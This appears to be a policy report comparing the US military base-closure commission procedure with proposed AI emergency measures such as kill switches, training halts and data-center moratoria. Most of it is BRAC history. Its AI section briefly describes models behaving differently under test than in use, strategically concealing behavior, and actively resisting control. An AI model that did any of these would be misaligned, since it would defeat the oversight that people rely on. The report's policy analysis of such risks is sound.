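# When a base-closure-style procedure would suit AI emergency measures

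## The base-closure procedure and the AI measures it might be applied to

The base-closure procedure (BRAC, short for base realignment and closure) is how the United States chose which surplus military bases to shut, in five rounds between 1988 and 2005. An independent commission settled on a list of bases, which took effect as a whole unless Congress rejected it. The same procedure might be used in an AI emergency to decide whether to shut down a model or halt the training of new ones. Congress wanted insulation, meaning rules that keep legislators, officials and lobbies from changing a decision item by item. Insulation could also be useful for AI decisions, because AI companies have as much reason to lobby as any town with an air base. But the procedure worked on bases under particular circumstances, its scope conditions, which may not hold for AI.

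### From the Pentagon's list to a closed base

The *Defense Base Closure and Realignment Act of 1990* set the procedure for every round after the first. The defense secretary first drew up a force-structure plan, which estimated the threats over the next six years, the likely funding and the units the armed forces would need. The plan could not refer, even indirectly, to any domestic base that might close. The secretary also published the criteria for choosing bases, took public comments on them for at least 30 days and sent them to Congress, which could reject them by passing a law. Only after these steps did the secretary issue the list of bases recommended for closure or realignment, with a justification for each. In the first round under the act, the list was due by April 15, 1991.

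The list went to a commission of eight members, whom the president nominated and the Senate confirmed. The commission held public hearings and could change the list, though not at will: it first had to find that the secretary had departed substantially from the force-structure plan and the criteria. Adding a base took more work than removing one, because the commission had to publish a notice 45 days before it reported and hold hearings on the addition. Dorothy Robyn (2023), in *Speaker McCarthy*, calls this role "appellate". The commission reviewed and adjusted judgments that the Pentagon had already made. (Robyn oversaw the military's bases during the Obama administration.)

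The commission reported to the president by July 1. The president then had until July 15 to approve the entire list or send it back with reasons. If the president sent it back, the commission could submit one revised list by August 15. The president could not remove one base and approve the rest at any stage, and Congress also had to accept or reject the list as a whole.

The first round worked slightly differently. Under the *Defense Authorization Amendments and Base Closure and Realignment Act* (1988), the defense secretary appointed a 12-member commission, which reviewed all the domestic bases itself. The secretary then had to accept all of its recommendations or none.

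Congress had 45 days to act after the president sent it the approved list. (In the first round, the period started on a fixed date, March 1, 1989.) The count paused whenever either chamber adjourned for more than three days, so the period could last much longer than 45 calendar days. During that time, Congress could stop the closures only by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval, which becomes law in the same way as a bill. The Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015) describes the shortcuts for bringing such a resolution to a vote. Congress had written the resolution's one-sentence text in advance, with a blank for the date. Members had 10 days to introduce it. If the armed services committee did not report it within 20 days, the committee lost control of it. Each chamber could debate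 it for at most two hours and could not amend it.

If no such resolution became law, the defense secretary had to begin the closures within two years and finish them within six. Before that, under the 1991 schedule, 91 days could pass between the secretary's list and the president's approval, and the congressional window added at least 45 more, so it could take four and a half months or longer before anyone could be certain that a base would close.

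### What silence does

Under the base-closure procedure, the commission's list took effect unless Congress acted to reject it, so Congress never had to vote for the list or for any single closure. Brito (2010), in *Running for Cover*, calls this silent approval and argues that it was the most important mechanism, though people often remember the procedure as an up-or-down vote on the list.

If Congress had to approve the list, supporters would need 218 of the 435 representatives and 51 of the 100 senators, with every member voting, and opponents could win by letting time run out. Under silent approval, the list stands unless opponents win a majority in both chambers and then get the signature of a president who has just approved the list. The Congressional Research Service notes that a veto is likely, and overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators.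 So 34 senators who side with the president are enough to save the list. Five disapproval resolutions have reached a floor vote, and none passed. The most votes any of them received was 85, against 324, in the House in 2005.

Congress's silence counted as consent only after an official who would have to answer for the closures had approved them. If the president did not certify a complete list by September 1, the round ended for that year. In 1989, no base could close until the defense secretary told Congress in writing that he accepted all of the recommendations.

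The insulation was also imperfect. Either chamber can waive its own rules of debate, even those set by statute, and in 2005 the House decided that only the majority leader or a designee could call up the resolution. But a single chamber could not reverse the default, because that would have required a new law.

### Four kinds of AI emergency measure

In this report, an AI emergency measure is a government order or rule, adopted in response to an urgent danger, that slows, restricts or stops an AI model, its training or the computers it runs on. Most recent preparedness work focuses on loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's intentions in a way that people cannot readily stop.

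The narrowest measure throttles or shuts down one model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical means to do this, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). It would also let homeland security officials order a shutdown, as Rozen (2026) reported in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*. The government has already come close to ordering one under older powers. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown, as Small Wars Journal recounted in *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The journal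 summarizes an analysis by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who concluded that the United States has enormous power of this kind and no coherent rules about when to use it.

A government can also hold back a model's release. China already requires certain public-facing models to pass a security assessment before launch, though the assessment mainly covers content and ordinary security. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) propose extending such checks to catastrophic risks. They point to a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, which sets "red lines" at unacceptable risks. A model crosses one of these lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread, and it may then face restrictions on further development or release. An emergency order would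 make such a line legally binding. There is some reason to want this, since developers can change voluntary limits. Zhang and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate.

Halting training above a certain size is a broader measure because it prevents new models from being built. The order needs a measurable cutoff, such as an amount of computing power, so that it stops frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models) but not university laboratories. The closest proposal in Congress is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3, 2026. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

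The order can also apply to the computers. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium that would forbid building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes a safety law. Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presents it as a pause to ensure the safety of humanity. Suspending data centers that are already running would be a much harsher step. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists shutting down particular computing clusters or entire cloud regions among the responses to a severe incident.

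The two Sanders bills are more precautions than emergency responses, since neither depends on an incident. They are still relevant because a government that wanted to stop AI training or data centers in a crisis would have to answer the same questions about scope.

### Who would notice, who would act, and how fast

Detection may be the hardest part of handling an AI incident, whereas nobody had to detect a surplus base. The task falls largely to the AI companies. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that early warning depends on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by its developer. Independent evaluators, the outside bodies that test models or investigate incidents, did little to validate either. Tests can also mislead, because a model may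 behave differently when tested than in use. If a developer has published a model's weights, so that anyone can run and modify it, there may be nobody monitoring how it is used.

People can observe an incident well and still not know whether it is an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Experts also disagree about what "loss of control" means. When Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reviewed 130 works on the subject, it found definitions so diverse that it sorted concrete scenarios instead. Some definitions include failures that already happen in current systems, while others apply only to far more advanced AI.

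Two papers propose ways to fill the gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a graded warning scale. Isolated incidents in deployed systems are level 2, evidence that a system is strategically concealing its behavior is level 4, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work, so a government would have to act before then. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* instead identifies a few events that should trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed harm, because the time to intervene may be short. These include a developer's loss of control over a model and the escape of a model's weights. Acting this early will produce some false alarms, and whoever sets the trigger has to decide how many to accept.

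Zhang and colleagues list several reporting deadlines, which give a rough idea of the pace lawmakers expect. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice sets two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. These deadlines cover only telling the authorities, and someone must still act on the report.

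Who can respond to an AI emergency depends on how far the trouble has spread. The developer can withdraw the model, and the company that rents out the computers can cut off the hardware. Gruetzemacher's framework describes three classes of increasing severity. In the mildest, the response disrupts no more than a single data center, and the developer may be able to handle it alone. In the second, the disruption extends to computing clusters, cloud regions and parts of the network. In the most severe, authorities shut down critical infrastructure such as electric power, accept catastrophic side effects, and need the highest level of political authorization. RAND has rehearsed decisions at about that level in exercises where participants play the senior officials of the US National Security Council during an AI crisis.

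Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidental losses of control from cases where an AI system actively resists control. Accidents can happen when many AI systems react to one another faster than people can follow. For these he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cutoffs like those that halt trading when a stock market falls, which engineers install beforehand and can reset quickly. Against a system that resists control, he wants deliberate steps, each authorized at a higher level than the last and kept in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. Circuit-breakers act too fast for a meeting, while the deliberate steps allow time for one but probably not for public hearings and a 45-day window.

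The remaining use for the procedure is preparing measures before a crisis. Chatham House, the London policy institute, expects that improvising a response from scratch in an AI crisis would take too long, and recommends ready-made options that governments can use when needed. A commission could spend four and a half months on such options without much difficulty, provided it finished before the crisis began.

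### Whether, how much, and whom

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers want kill switches but leave unclear who would use them, what they would shut off, and when using them would be justified. It is hard to say in the abstract who should decide, because an emergency measure involves three decisions that different bodies could make: whether there is an emergency, how much to restrict, and which models or developers to restrict. The restriction could be a throttle or a shutdown, for a week or until further notice, and could apply to one model, one company, or every developer above some size.

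The Commerce Department made all three decisions in a single order on June 12. It decided that there was cause to act, that foreign nationals should lose access altogether, and that this should apply to two models from one company. The order unintentionally cut off everyone, not just foreign nationals. Officials could just as easily agree on one of these decisions and disagree on another. They may agree that a rogue model is an emergency but disagree about whether throttling it is enough. Or they may agree to shut it down but disagree about what to do with a rival company's model that has the same abilities and has not yet done anything wrong.

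In base closure, different people made these decisions at different times. Congress decided whether to close bases when it authorized a round. The Pentagon largely determined how much to close through a force-structure plan, which had to describe the future military without mentioning which domestic bases might go. The 1990 act set no target number, though, so the commission also changed the total slightly whenever it added or removed a base. Congress mainly handed over the choice of whose bases would close. The procedure worked in large part because members broadly agreed that many bases had to close. As Brito observes, people could agree on that and still want their own hometown's base left alone.

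## The base-closure rounds of 1988 to 1995

### Eleven years without a major closure

Between 1977 and 1988, members of Congress protected their hometown bases so well that not one major base closed. In the 1960s, the Pentagon had chosen which bases to close and closed them despite members' complaints at hearings. According to Brito, it announced 954 realignments between 1960 and 1969 and completed all but two. Its timing caused resentment, as when it released a list of 95 bases two weeks after the 1964 election. When more large cuts followed the Vietnam War, Congress changed the law.

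The new law, which Congress passed in 1976 and made permanent a year later, slowed closures without forbidding them. Twight (1989) explains in *Institutional Underpinnings of Parochialism* that the Pentagon had to announce that a base was a candidate, study the environmental effects, justify its final decision in detail, and then wait 60 days. An environmental study could take two years. Opponents could then go to court to have it redone, and Congress could refuse to pay for new buildings at the bases due to receive the displaced units. Brito adds that once a competent legislator could reliably save a base, no legislator could risk not trying.

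The Pentagon proposed no closures from 1979 to 1985. When it tried again in its budget request for fiscal year 1988, each service offered one base. The Army soon withdrew its candidate, a laboratory in Watertown, Massachusetts. It blamed errors in the data, but a Pentagon official told Twight that the state's legislators had applied pressure. The Air Force offered Mather Air Force Base in California, and Congress banned spending even to study closing it.

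Some of the bases that stayed open were hard to justify. Kenneth Mayer's *The Limits of Delegation* (Cato Institute, 1999) gives the example of Fort Douglas in Salt Lake City, which the Army set up in 1862 to protect stagecoach and telegraph routes. By the 1980s it had shrunk to one percent of its original size, and much of what remained was in the middle of a university campus. The Naval Academy had its own dairy farm, which dated from a typhoid outbreak in 1911. When the Navy tried to close the farm in 1965, Congress passed a law forbidding it. The ban lasted until 1998, although buying milk would have saved the academy $260,000 a year.

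Mayer calls this a collective dilemma, in which members' individually sensible choices produce a result that nearly all of them dislike. Because closing a base saves every taxpayer a little but costs one district a lot, that district's representative fights hard and nobody else has much reason to fight back.

### How Armey's bill passed

In 1987 Dick Armey, a Republican representative from Texas with no base in his district, proposed that a commission select bases for closure. The defense secretary would then be free to close any of them, regardless of environmental rules. The proposal was ahead by 15 votes when the time for voting ran out, but Democratic leaders held the vote open until enough members had switched sides to defeat it, 192 to 197.

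Brito attributes the defeat largely to distrust of the executive. A secretary who could pick from the commission's list could close the bases of the president's opponents and spare everyone else's. Armey returned in 1988 with more than 100 co-sponsors, and the final version of the bill required the secretary to accept the whole list or none of it. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had also named most of the commissioners before Congress voted. Twight notes that members could therefore judge the commissioners before giving them power. The timing helped too, since the Reagan administration was about to leave office and could take some of the blame. The president signed the bill on October 24, 1988.

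### What four rounds closed and saved

The procedure then survived every attempt to overturn its results. The table gives the outcome of each round, mostly from the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* (2004). The House votes of 1989 and 1995 come from Brito and Mayer. (The Congressional Research Service puts the 1995 majority at 345 instead of 343.)

| Round | What the commission recommended | House vote on rejecting the list | Savings forecast at the time |
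|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 145 closures and realignments | 43 to 381 (in 1989) | $694 million a year |
| 1991 | 82 closures and realignments | 60 to 364 | $1.5 billion a year after 1997 |
| 1993 | 130 closures, 45 realignments | No resolution passed | $2.3 billion a year after 1999 |
| 1995 | 79 closures, 26 realignments | 75 to 343 | $19.3 billion over 20 years |

The four lists included 98 major bases. Many of the other entries were small, and a realigned base could gain units. Schwalbe's *Organizational Institutionalization of BRAC* cites the Pentagon's estimate that the department shed about 21 percent of its domestic infrastructure. In 2004 the defense secretary still reported a surplus of 24 percent.

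The early savings forecasts were too high. In *Military Bases* (1989), the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that closing or realigning 15 bases from the first round would save between $400 million and $453 million a year, compared with the $623 million the commission had claimed. GAO also found that closing the Presidio of San Francisco might pay for itself in seven years, or never. Still, the total savings were large. Schwalbe cites a later GAO estimate that the four rounds had saved $16.7 billion by 2001 and would save $6.6 billion a year thereafter. That estimate omits $1.5 billion in aid to communities and $3.5 billion in environmental cleanup, and subtracting both from the savings to 2001 leaves roughly $12 billion. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Base Instincts* (2025) gives a figure of $13.8 billion a year, but this is adjusted for inflation and includes the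 2005 round.

### Five conditions

Mayer, Brito and Robyn have each tried to explain why the procedure worked. None of them sets out exactly the following list, but together their explanations come to five scope conditions:

1. Nearly everyone agrees on the goal.
2. The losses are local, and nobody yet knows where they will fall.
3. The task is narrow, and the units to choose among are comparable.
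4. The people choosing are trusted experts who work from checked data.
5. The executive does not steer the list.

By 1988, almost everyone in Congress had a reason to support closing bases. Some members wanted to reduce the deficit, while others hoped to spend the money on civilian programs. Even supporters of a strong military had a reason, because the defense budget had been falling for three years and surplus bases used money they wanted to spend elsewhere. A presidential panel on government waste had estimated that closing obsolete bases could save $2 billion a year. Robyn considers it essential that everyone involved agreed a round of closures would benefit the many, although it would hurt a few.

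The agreement was enough to get a commission started, but it did not cover how many bases should close. The 1988 commission also set itself no savings target.

### Voting before anyone knows who loses

Members voted for the procedure before they knew which bases would close, so no one yet knew who would be harmed. Mayer calls this a veil of ignorance, a term borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls.

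An example with invented numbers shows why the timing matters. Suppose that 200 of the 435 House districts have a base and that 20 of those will lose it. Together, the 20 closures bring every district 20 units of benefit, but each district that loses its base also loses 100 units. Before the list comes out, a district with a base has a one-in-ten chance of losing it. Its expected net gain is 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 10, so its representative backs the procedure. The 235 districts without a base expect the full 20, so their representatives back it too. Once the list is out, the 20 districts on it each face a net loss of 80 (20 − 100 = −80), while every other district gains 20. The representatives of those 20 districts would now like to undo the deal, but they have only 20 of the 435 votes.

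If Congress instead considers the same closures one at a time, the first host loses 99 units overall and the other 434 districts gain 1 each, with no promise that the other 19 closures will follow. A representative with a base will therefore oppose the first closure if letting it through would raise the risk to their own base by more than about one percentage point. If all 199 of the other base districts oppose it for this reason, the host starts with 200 votes and needs 18 more for a majority. It can get them by trading favors worth slightly more than 1 unit each, which together are worth far less than the 99 it would lose.

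The same tactic fails against the full list. The other 180 base districts now know that they are safe, so the 20 hosts need 198 more votes, and each will take more than 20 units to win. The total is more than 3,960 units, but the hosts stand to lose only 1,600 between them. The all-or-nothing rule forbids amendments, so the hosts also cannot recruit allies by offering to take a few bases off the list.

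Congress used something close to the one-at-a-time version in 1990. *Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) describes how the House Armed Services Committee tried to close the naval base on Staten Island, which many people had long considered superfluous. Several Democrats from nearby districts also opposed the base. Susan Molinari, who represented Staten Island, was new to the House, but she warned colleagues that their own installations could be next. She won enough support to gut the proposal, and the base stayed open.

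Some members of Congress could already guess that their bases were likely to close, and they opposed the 1988 bill. According to Epstein and O'Halloran, one of them, Herbert Bateman of Virginia, got Congress to require that any closure pay for itself within six years. His district contained Fort Monroe, where the ground still held unexploded Confederate artillery shells. Because of the cost of cleaning it up, closing the base would not have paid for itself for at least 25 years, and Fort Monroe stayed off the list.

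Brito therefore thinks that the veil mattered more for what it hid from voters than for what it hid from members. Members could vote for the popular idea of cutting waste and then blame the commission if it picked their base. They could even gain from losing if they fought hard. Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania voted for the 1990 act, but when the Philadelphia shipyard appeared on the 1991 list, he took the matter to the Supreme Court and argued it himself. He lost, and people in Philadelphia praised him for trying. Frank Tejeda, who represented San Antonio, told the House in 1995 that his protest was probably fruitless and amounted to a "primal scream".

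The 100-unit loss in the example is the loss a representative fears. Towns near closed bases often fared better. Mayer cites studies that found the economic damage was much milder than people had predicted, and many towns were better off in the long run. But those later gains did little to reassure a representative who faced an election before they arrived.

### A narrow task

Military bases are fairly easy to compare. *Base Realignments and Closures* (Defense Secretary's Commission on Base Realignment and Closure, 1988) describes how the commission compared them. The commission began with more than 2,300 installations and sorted them into categories by mission, so that it would compare training bases with training bases and depots with depots. For most categories, it rated each base on 21 physical attributes as marginal, acceptable or fully satisfactory, and gave more weight to the attributes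 that mattered more for that kind of base. It also looked for categories with more capacity than the armed forces needed.

The commission then worked out where the units at each candidate base could go. It looked for the destination that would most improve their work, checked that the new base had room, and calculated whether the savings would repay the cost of moving within six years. The commissioners stated that there was no "magic formula" for producing the list and that they had also relied on their own judgment.

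Mayer argues that Congress gives an outside body more power when that body has less to decide. A commission can compare two air bases and say which is less cost-effective, but it cannot compare a subsidy for public transport with financial aid for students in the same way, because that comparison depends on what people value. According to Robyn, individual closures had nothing to do with the larger divisions in Congress over party or policy, so local interests were the only obstacle.

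The task was narrow partly because the commission chose not to question how large the armed forces should be. It therefore accepted the Navy's plan for a 600-ship fleet and found little to close in the Navy. Some installations were also hard to compare. The commission put laboratories, medical facilities and intelligence sites into a sixth group called "all other" and had to write separate criteria for it.

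### Trusted experts and checked data

Congress made some effort to find commissioners it could trust. Carlucci consulted lawmakers widely before choosing them, and persuaded two former members of Congress, one from each party, to co-chair the commission. The other members included retired generals, industrialists and an environmental expert. Under the 1988 act, no more than half of the professional staff could be people who had worked for the Defense Department in the previous year. The 1990 act capped Pentagon employees on loan at a third of the commission's staff.

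The data still came mainly from the military. In 1988 the commission hired independent experts to check each step of its analysis and test samples of the raw data, and they found the data sound. GAO partly disagreed. It found that the commission had counted the floor space of some buildings twice and recorded the wrong acreage for some bases, and that correcting such errors changed how some bases ranked. GAO blamed weak controls and a lack of time, since the commission had done its cost analysis and written its report in about two months. But GAO still judged the method generally sound.

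Congress responded by building more checks into the 1990 act. The Pentagon now had to certify its data, and GAO had to review the secretary's list while the commission was still considering it. In 1991 GAO found the Army's recommendations well supported and the Air Force's adequately documented, but the Navy had kept such poor records that GAO could not evaluate its bases independently. Thomas Eagleton, a member of the 1988 commission, had already complained at the end of its report that the Navy had "stonewalled and got away with it".

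Writers disagree about how independent the 1988 commission was. Brito, relying on a dissertation by Brian Kehl, writes that it approved every closure the Pentagon recommended and added none of its own. Mayer describes all four commissions as working from a Pentagon list. But the 1988 commission's own report mentions no such list. According to the report, the services supplied data, advised on their missions and nominated bases to receive displaced units, while the commission identified the bases to close. In the commission's transcript of November 28, 1988, the members are still making tentative decisions, which they expect to finalize on December 13. The Congressional Research Service considers the secretary's initial list the main innovation of the 1990 act, which suggests that the 1988 commission did not start from one.

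So Brito and Mayer are probably wrong on this point, though the Pentagon did influence the result. The Air Force's existing plans to consolidate gave the commission many of its opportunities. The correction affects Brito's broader argument. He says the first commission left the Pentagon's list alone while later ones changed it, and he takes the changes as a sign of politics. If there was no list in 1988, the first commission could not have left one alone. The later commissions changed lists because the 1990 act had given them that job.

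### An executive that does not steer

The distrust that had defeated Armey's first bill was long-standing. Lyndon Johnson supposedly closed air bases in districts that had voted against him, and Richard Nixon supposedly did the same to Massachusetts, the only state he lost in 1972. Mayer repeats a story that Sam Rayburn, the longtime Speaker of the House, told new members not to seek bases because the Pentagon would then have leverage over them.

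Defense secretaries gave Congress new reasons for suspicion. In 1986, when Congress asked for cuts to the defense budget, Caspar Weinberger offered to close three bases, each in the district of a leading Democrat, including Speaker Tip O'Neill. In January 1990, after the first commission had finished, Dick Cheney published his own list of 55 closures and realignments. According to Mayer, Democrats complained that 98 percent of the job losses would fall in their districts, and Epstein and O'Halloran put the share above 99 percent. Democrats held about 60 percent of House seats at the time. Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, rejected the list and said the only fair way to draw up another was through a new commission.

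Such suspicions can reduce support for the procedure, as the voting example shows. Suppose the secretary can arrange for all 20 closures to fall among 80 base districts that the other party holds. Each of those districts then has a one-in-four chance of losing its base, so its expected gain from the procedure is 20 − 0.25 × 100 = −5. Its representative should vote against the procedure, even though the closures are worth as much to the country as before. The other 120 base districts have an expected gain of the full 20, so their representatives will probably support it.

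Under the 1990 act, Cheney drew up another list in April 1991, but this time he had to follow published criteria, and both GAO and a commission would review his choices. Aspin said that the new list appeared fair at first glance, but Joseph Moakley, a Massachusetts Democrat, thought that Democratic strongholds had again suffered most. Cheney replied that he did not know how many of the bases were in either party's districts. The dispute was much milder than in 1990, and the House later upheld the list by 364 to 60.

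### Where the three authors differ

Robyn and Brito disagree most about how much the circumstances mattered. Robyn doubts that Congress would adopt the procedure where the goal is disputed or the opposition is more than local. Brito gives more credit to the design, especially silent approval and the political cover it gave members. He thinks the procedure could work for other federal spending if Congress keeps the important parts.

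Mayer agrees with Robyn that the procedure suits few other problems, but he also has reservations about using it for bases. He thinks the closures were good and long overdue, but he objects to getting them from a largely unaccountable body on which the affected communities had no representative. Members of Congress are supposed to make difficult decisions and answer for them. Brito regards the political cover as perhaps the procedure's greatest strength, whereas Mayer sees it as a drawback that the results had to justify.

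Brito and Mayer also date the process's decline differently, and there is evidence for both accounts. Brito considers the first round the cleanest and thinks lobbies got better at influencing each later round. Mayer thinks the consensus lasted for three rounds and broke down in the fourth, when the White House interfered.

### Lobbies learn the procedure

In 1988, the commission's deadline came little more than two months after the new law, and Brito argues that lobbies had no time to organize. This somewhat overstates the rush, since the commission had been working since May and holding public hearings since June. But nobody had seen the procedure before, and the most obviously useless bases were still open. In later rounds, communities had more time and had watched the earlier rounds.

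By 1993, members of Congress were intervening before the commission had received the Pentagon's list. Kehl, whom Brito quotes, found that someone leaked the Pentagon's internal recommendations to the *New York Times* about a week early. Members lobbied hard, and three California installations disappeared from the list: McClellan Air Force Base, the Long Beach Naval Shipyard and the Presidio of Monterey. In 1995, local governments and community groups in southern California spent close to $1 million lobbying the commission. Long Beach and Los Angeles spent at least $230,000 of this defending the shipyard.

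Kehl also found that 16 of the 18 bases that the commissions removed from the Pentagon's closure lists had a home-state senator on a key defense committee. In 1991, three of the four bases removed had a senator on the Armed Services Committee. In 1993, eight of the nine had a senator on that committee or on the one that controls defense appropriations, as did all five in 1995.

It is impossible to tell from this how much protection a committee seat provided without knowing how many of the bases that closed also had a senator on these committees. Many may have, since senators from states with many bases tend to seek those seats. Better evidence exists for an earlier period. Twight cites a study by Douglas Arnold of Army and Air Force decisions between 1952 and 1974. Arnold found that bases without a representative on the military committees were more than twice as likely to close, even after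 he controlled for their size. This influence probably did not vanish completely in 1988.

The lobbies did not always win, however. Commissions in the 1990s changed only about 15 percent of the Pentagon's recommendations, according to Schwalbe. Three California installations escaped in 1993, but lobbying delayed the listing of two of them, McClellan and the Long Beach shipyard, by only two years. *Another BRAC Now* (2018) concludes that the first four rounds let the military make its decisions without undue political interference. That seems too generous for the later rounds, but the procedure still restrained local interests a good deal compared with the years before 1988, when a single determined representative could usually save a base.

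### Kelly and McClellan

The White House did the more serious damage. In June 1995, the commission voted to close the aircraft maintenance depots at McClellan, near Sacramento, and at Kelly Air Force Base in San Antonio. The Air Force had too little work for its five depots, and the commission wanted to move everything to the other three. Mayer puts the expected job losses at about 11,000 at McClellan and 12,000 at Kelly, more than at any other base in the four rounds. California and Texas were also important to President Clinton's chances of re-election in 1996.

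The Pentagon had not proposed either closure and argued that both would disrupt Air Force operations. Clinton objected that California had already suffered about half of the defense job losses in the earlier rounds, though it had only about 15 percent of the military workforce. These concerns were reasonable, but under the all-or-nothing rule Clinton could save the two depots only by rejecting the whole list, and congressional leaders warned him not to.

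The Pentagon then found a way around the rule by proposing to close the depots officially but hire private contractors to do the same maintenance in the same place, which would preserve most of the jobs. It had already done this on a smaller scale at an Air Force center in Ohio, after the 1993 round. Once he had the plan, Clinton approved the list on July 13 and told Congress that any attempt to restrict the plan would violate the base-closure law. Republicans replied that the plan itself violated the law. The commission had wanted to close the depots because there were too many of them, so the plan also threatened much of the saving.

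In September the House voted 343 to 75 to let the list stand. The rules had protected the list from Congress and the president, but they did much less to limit what the executive did with a base once the list was final. In October 1996, less than three weeks before the election, Clinton told workers at Kelly that for five more years they would keep the jobs they would have had without the closure.

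The argument continued for years. In 1997, representatives with depots in their districts tried to forbid private maintenance work at Kelly and McClellan while the other three depots had spare capacity. After a veto threat, Congress settled for letting the government depots compete with contractors for the work. Then, in April 1998, someone leaked a memo by the acting Air Force secretary, which suggested that the White House wanted the defense company Lockheed Martin to bid for the McClellan work and do it in California. Lockheed Martin bid and lost to a partnership between the Utah depot and Boeing, but Representative Norman Sisisky had already told the acting secretary that the memo had destroyed any chance of new base-closure rounds.

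Congress lost interest for other reasons besides Clinton's conduct. Defense Secretary William Cohen admitted that all the easy choices were gone. The federal budget was also moving from deficit to surplus, so the savings seemed less urgent just as the remaining closures became more painful. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Base Closure Flap* (1998) blamed a small but powerful group of lawmakers who wanted to protect the depots and shipyards, along with the usual reluctance to close bases in an election year. But the article also reported widespread anger at Clinton over the 1995 round, and Mayer considers that anger an important cause. Congress turned down the Pentagon's requests for new rounds in 1997, 1998 and 1999. It authorized another round, for 2005, only after Clinton had left office, and has authorized none since.

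## Two attempts to copy the procedure: deficit commissions and the Medicare payment board

The early rounds of base closures made the procedure a popular model. According to Mayer, members of Congress had proposed similar commissions for Medicare, campaign finance, farm offices and Amtrak stations by the early 1990s, but none of these efforts had achieved much by 1999. Two later attempts got further. In January 2010, 53 senators voted for a task force to reduce the federal deficit, but the proposal needed 60 votes. Later that year, Congress created a board to restrain spending on Medicare, the public health insurance program that mainly serves older Americans. The board had never met when Congress abolished it in 2018.

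### The Conrad-Gregg task force

Senator Kent Conrad, the Democrat who chaired the Budget Committee, and Judd Gregg, its senior Republican, wanted to slow the growth of the national debt, which had passed $12 trillion. They first introduced their bill in 2007, and in 2010 they offered it as an amendment to a bill raising the limit on federal borrowing. The amendment (Congressional Record, 2010) provided for a task force of 16 sitting members of Congress, the Treasury secretary and one other executive official. The four party leaders in Congress would each choose four of the legislators. The task force could recommend changes to any federal spending or revenue, but 14 of its 18 members had to agree. It would vote in the week after the November 2010 elections, and Congress would vote on its recommendations by December 23, without amending them.

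Gregg said that base closure had inspired the plan, but Brito considers the resemblance superficial and calls the task force a miniature Congress. The base commissioners had no seats in Congress to defend, and they only had to choose bases. The task force could have raised taxes, cut benefits or done both, and no criteria limited its choices.

The greatest difference was in the voting rules. Five of the task force's 18 members could have blocked a plan. If it got through, 41 senators or 175 representatives could have stopped it in Congress, even by staying away, because passage required three-fifths of all members, not just of those voting. But 34 senators who sided with the president were enough to keep a base-closure list in force.

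Some supporters missed this difference. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California pointed out that Congress could vote down the base commissions' recommendations, and said that Conrad-Gregg would give it the same power, according to the Congressional Record's *Conrad-Gregg Amendment* (2010). Conrad saw the difference and presented it as a strength, telling the Senate that his plan "leaves no place to hide", although base closure had worked partly because it let members avoid blame.

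These departures from the base-closure model followed largely from Conrad and Gregg's decision to let the task force consider the whole budget. Feinstein had earlier proposed a commission of outsiders, and colleagues objected that only elected members should recommend anything that might raise taxes. Brito concedes that a three-fifths vote was probably appropriate for a body with so much discretion. Silent approval would have allowed the task force to raise taxes without any vote in Congress, which few senators would likely have accepted.

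### The vote in the Senate

Max Baucus, the Montana Democrat who led the opposition, said that senators all agreed on reducing the deficit and disagreed only about how, according to the Congressional Record's *Increasing the Statutory Limit on the Public Debt* (2010). Members of Congress had likewise agreed on closing bases but not on which ones. In 1988, though, a member whose own base was safe had little reason to care which others closed, while senators in 2010 cared about every part of a possible plan, wherever its effects fell. Conrad reported that groups on the right were calling senators to warn about higher taxes, while groups on the left warned about cuts to entitlements, the programs such as Social Security and Medicare that pay everyone who qualifies. Many of these people preferred the existing deficit to the other side's way of reducing it.

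The opponents also had members all over the country. On January 15, the National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare (2010) warned senators that a vote for the task force would signal to older Americans that Congress was willing to cut their benefits. AARP (2010), which represents older Americans, reported that its members had contacted their senators to oppose the plan. It had nearly 40 million members, or about 92,000 for every House district. A base-closure list left most districts unharmed, so their representatives could protect it, whereas a cut to Social Security leaves no such majority.

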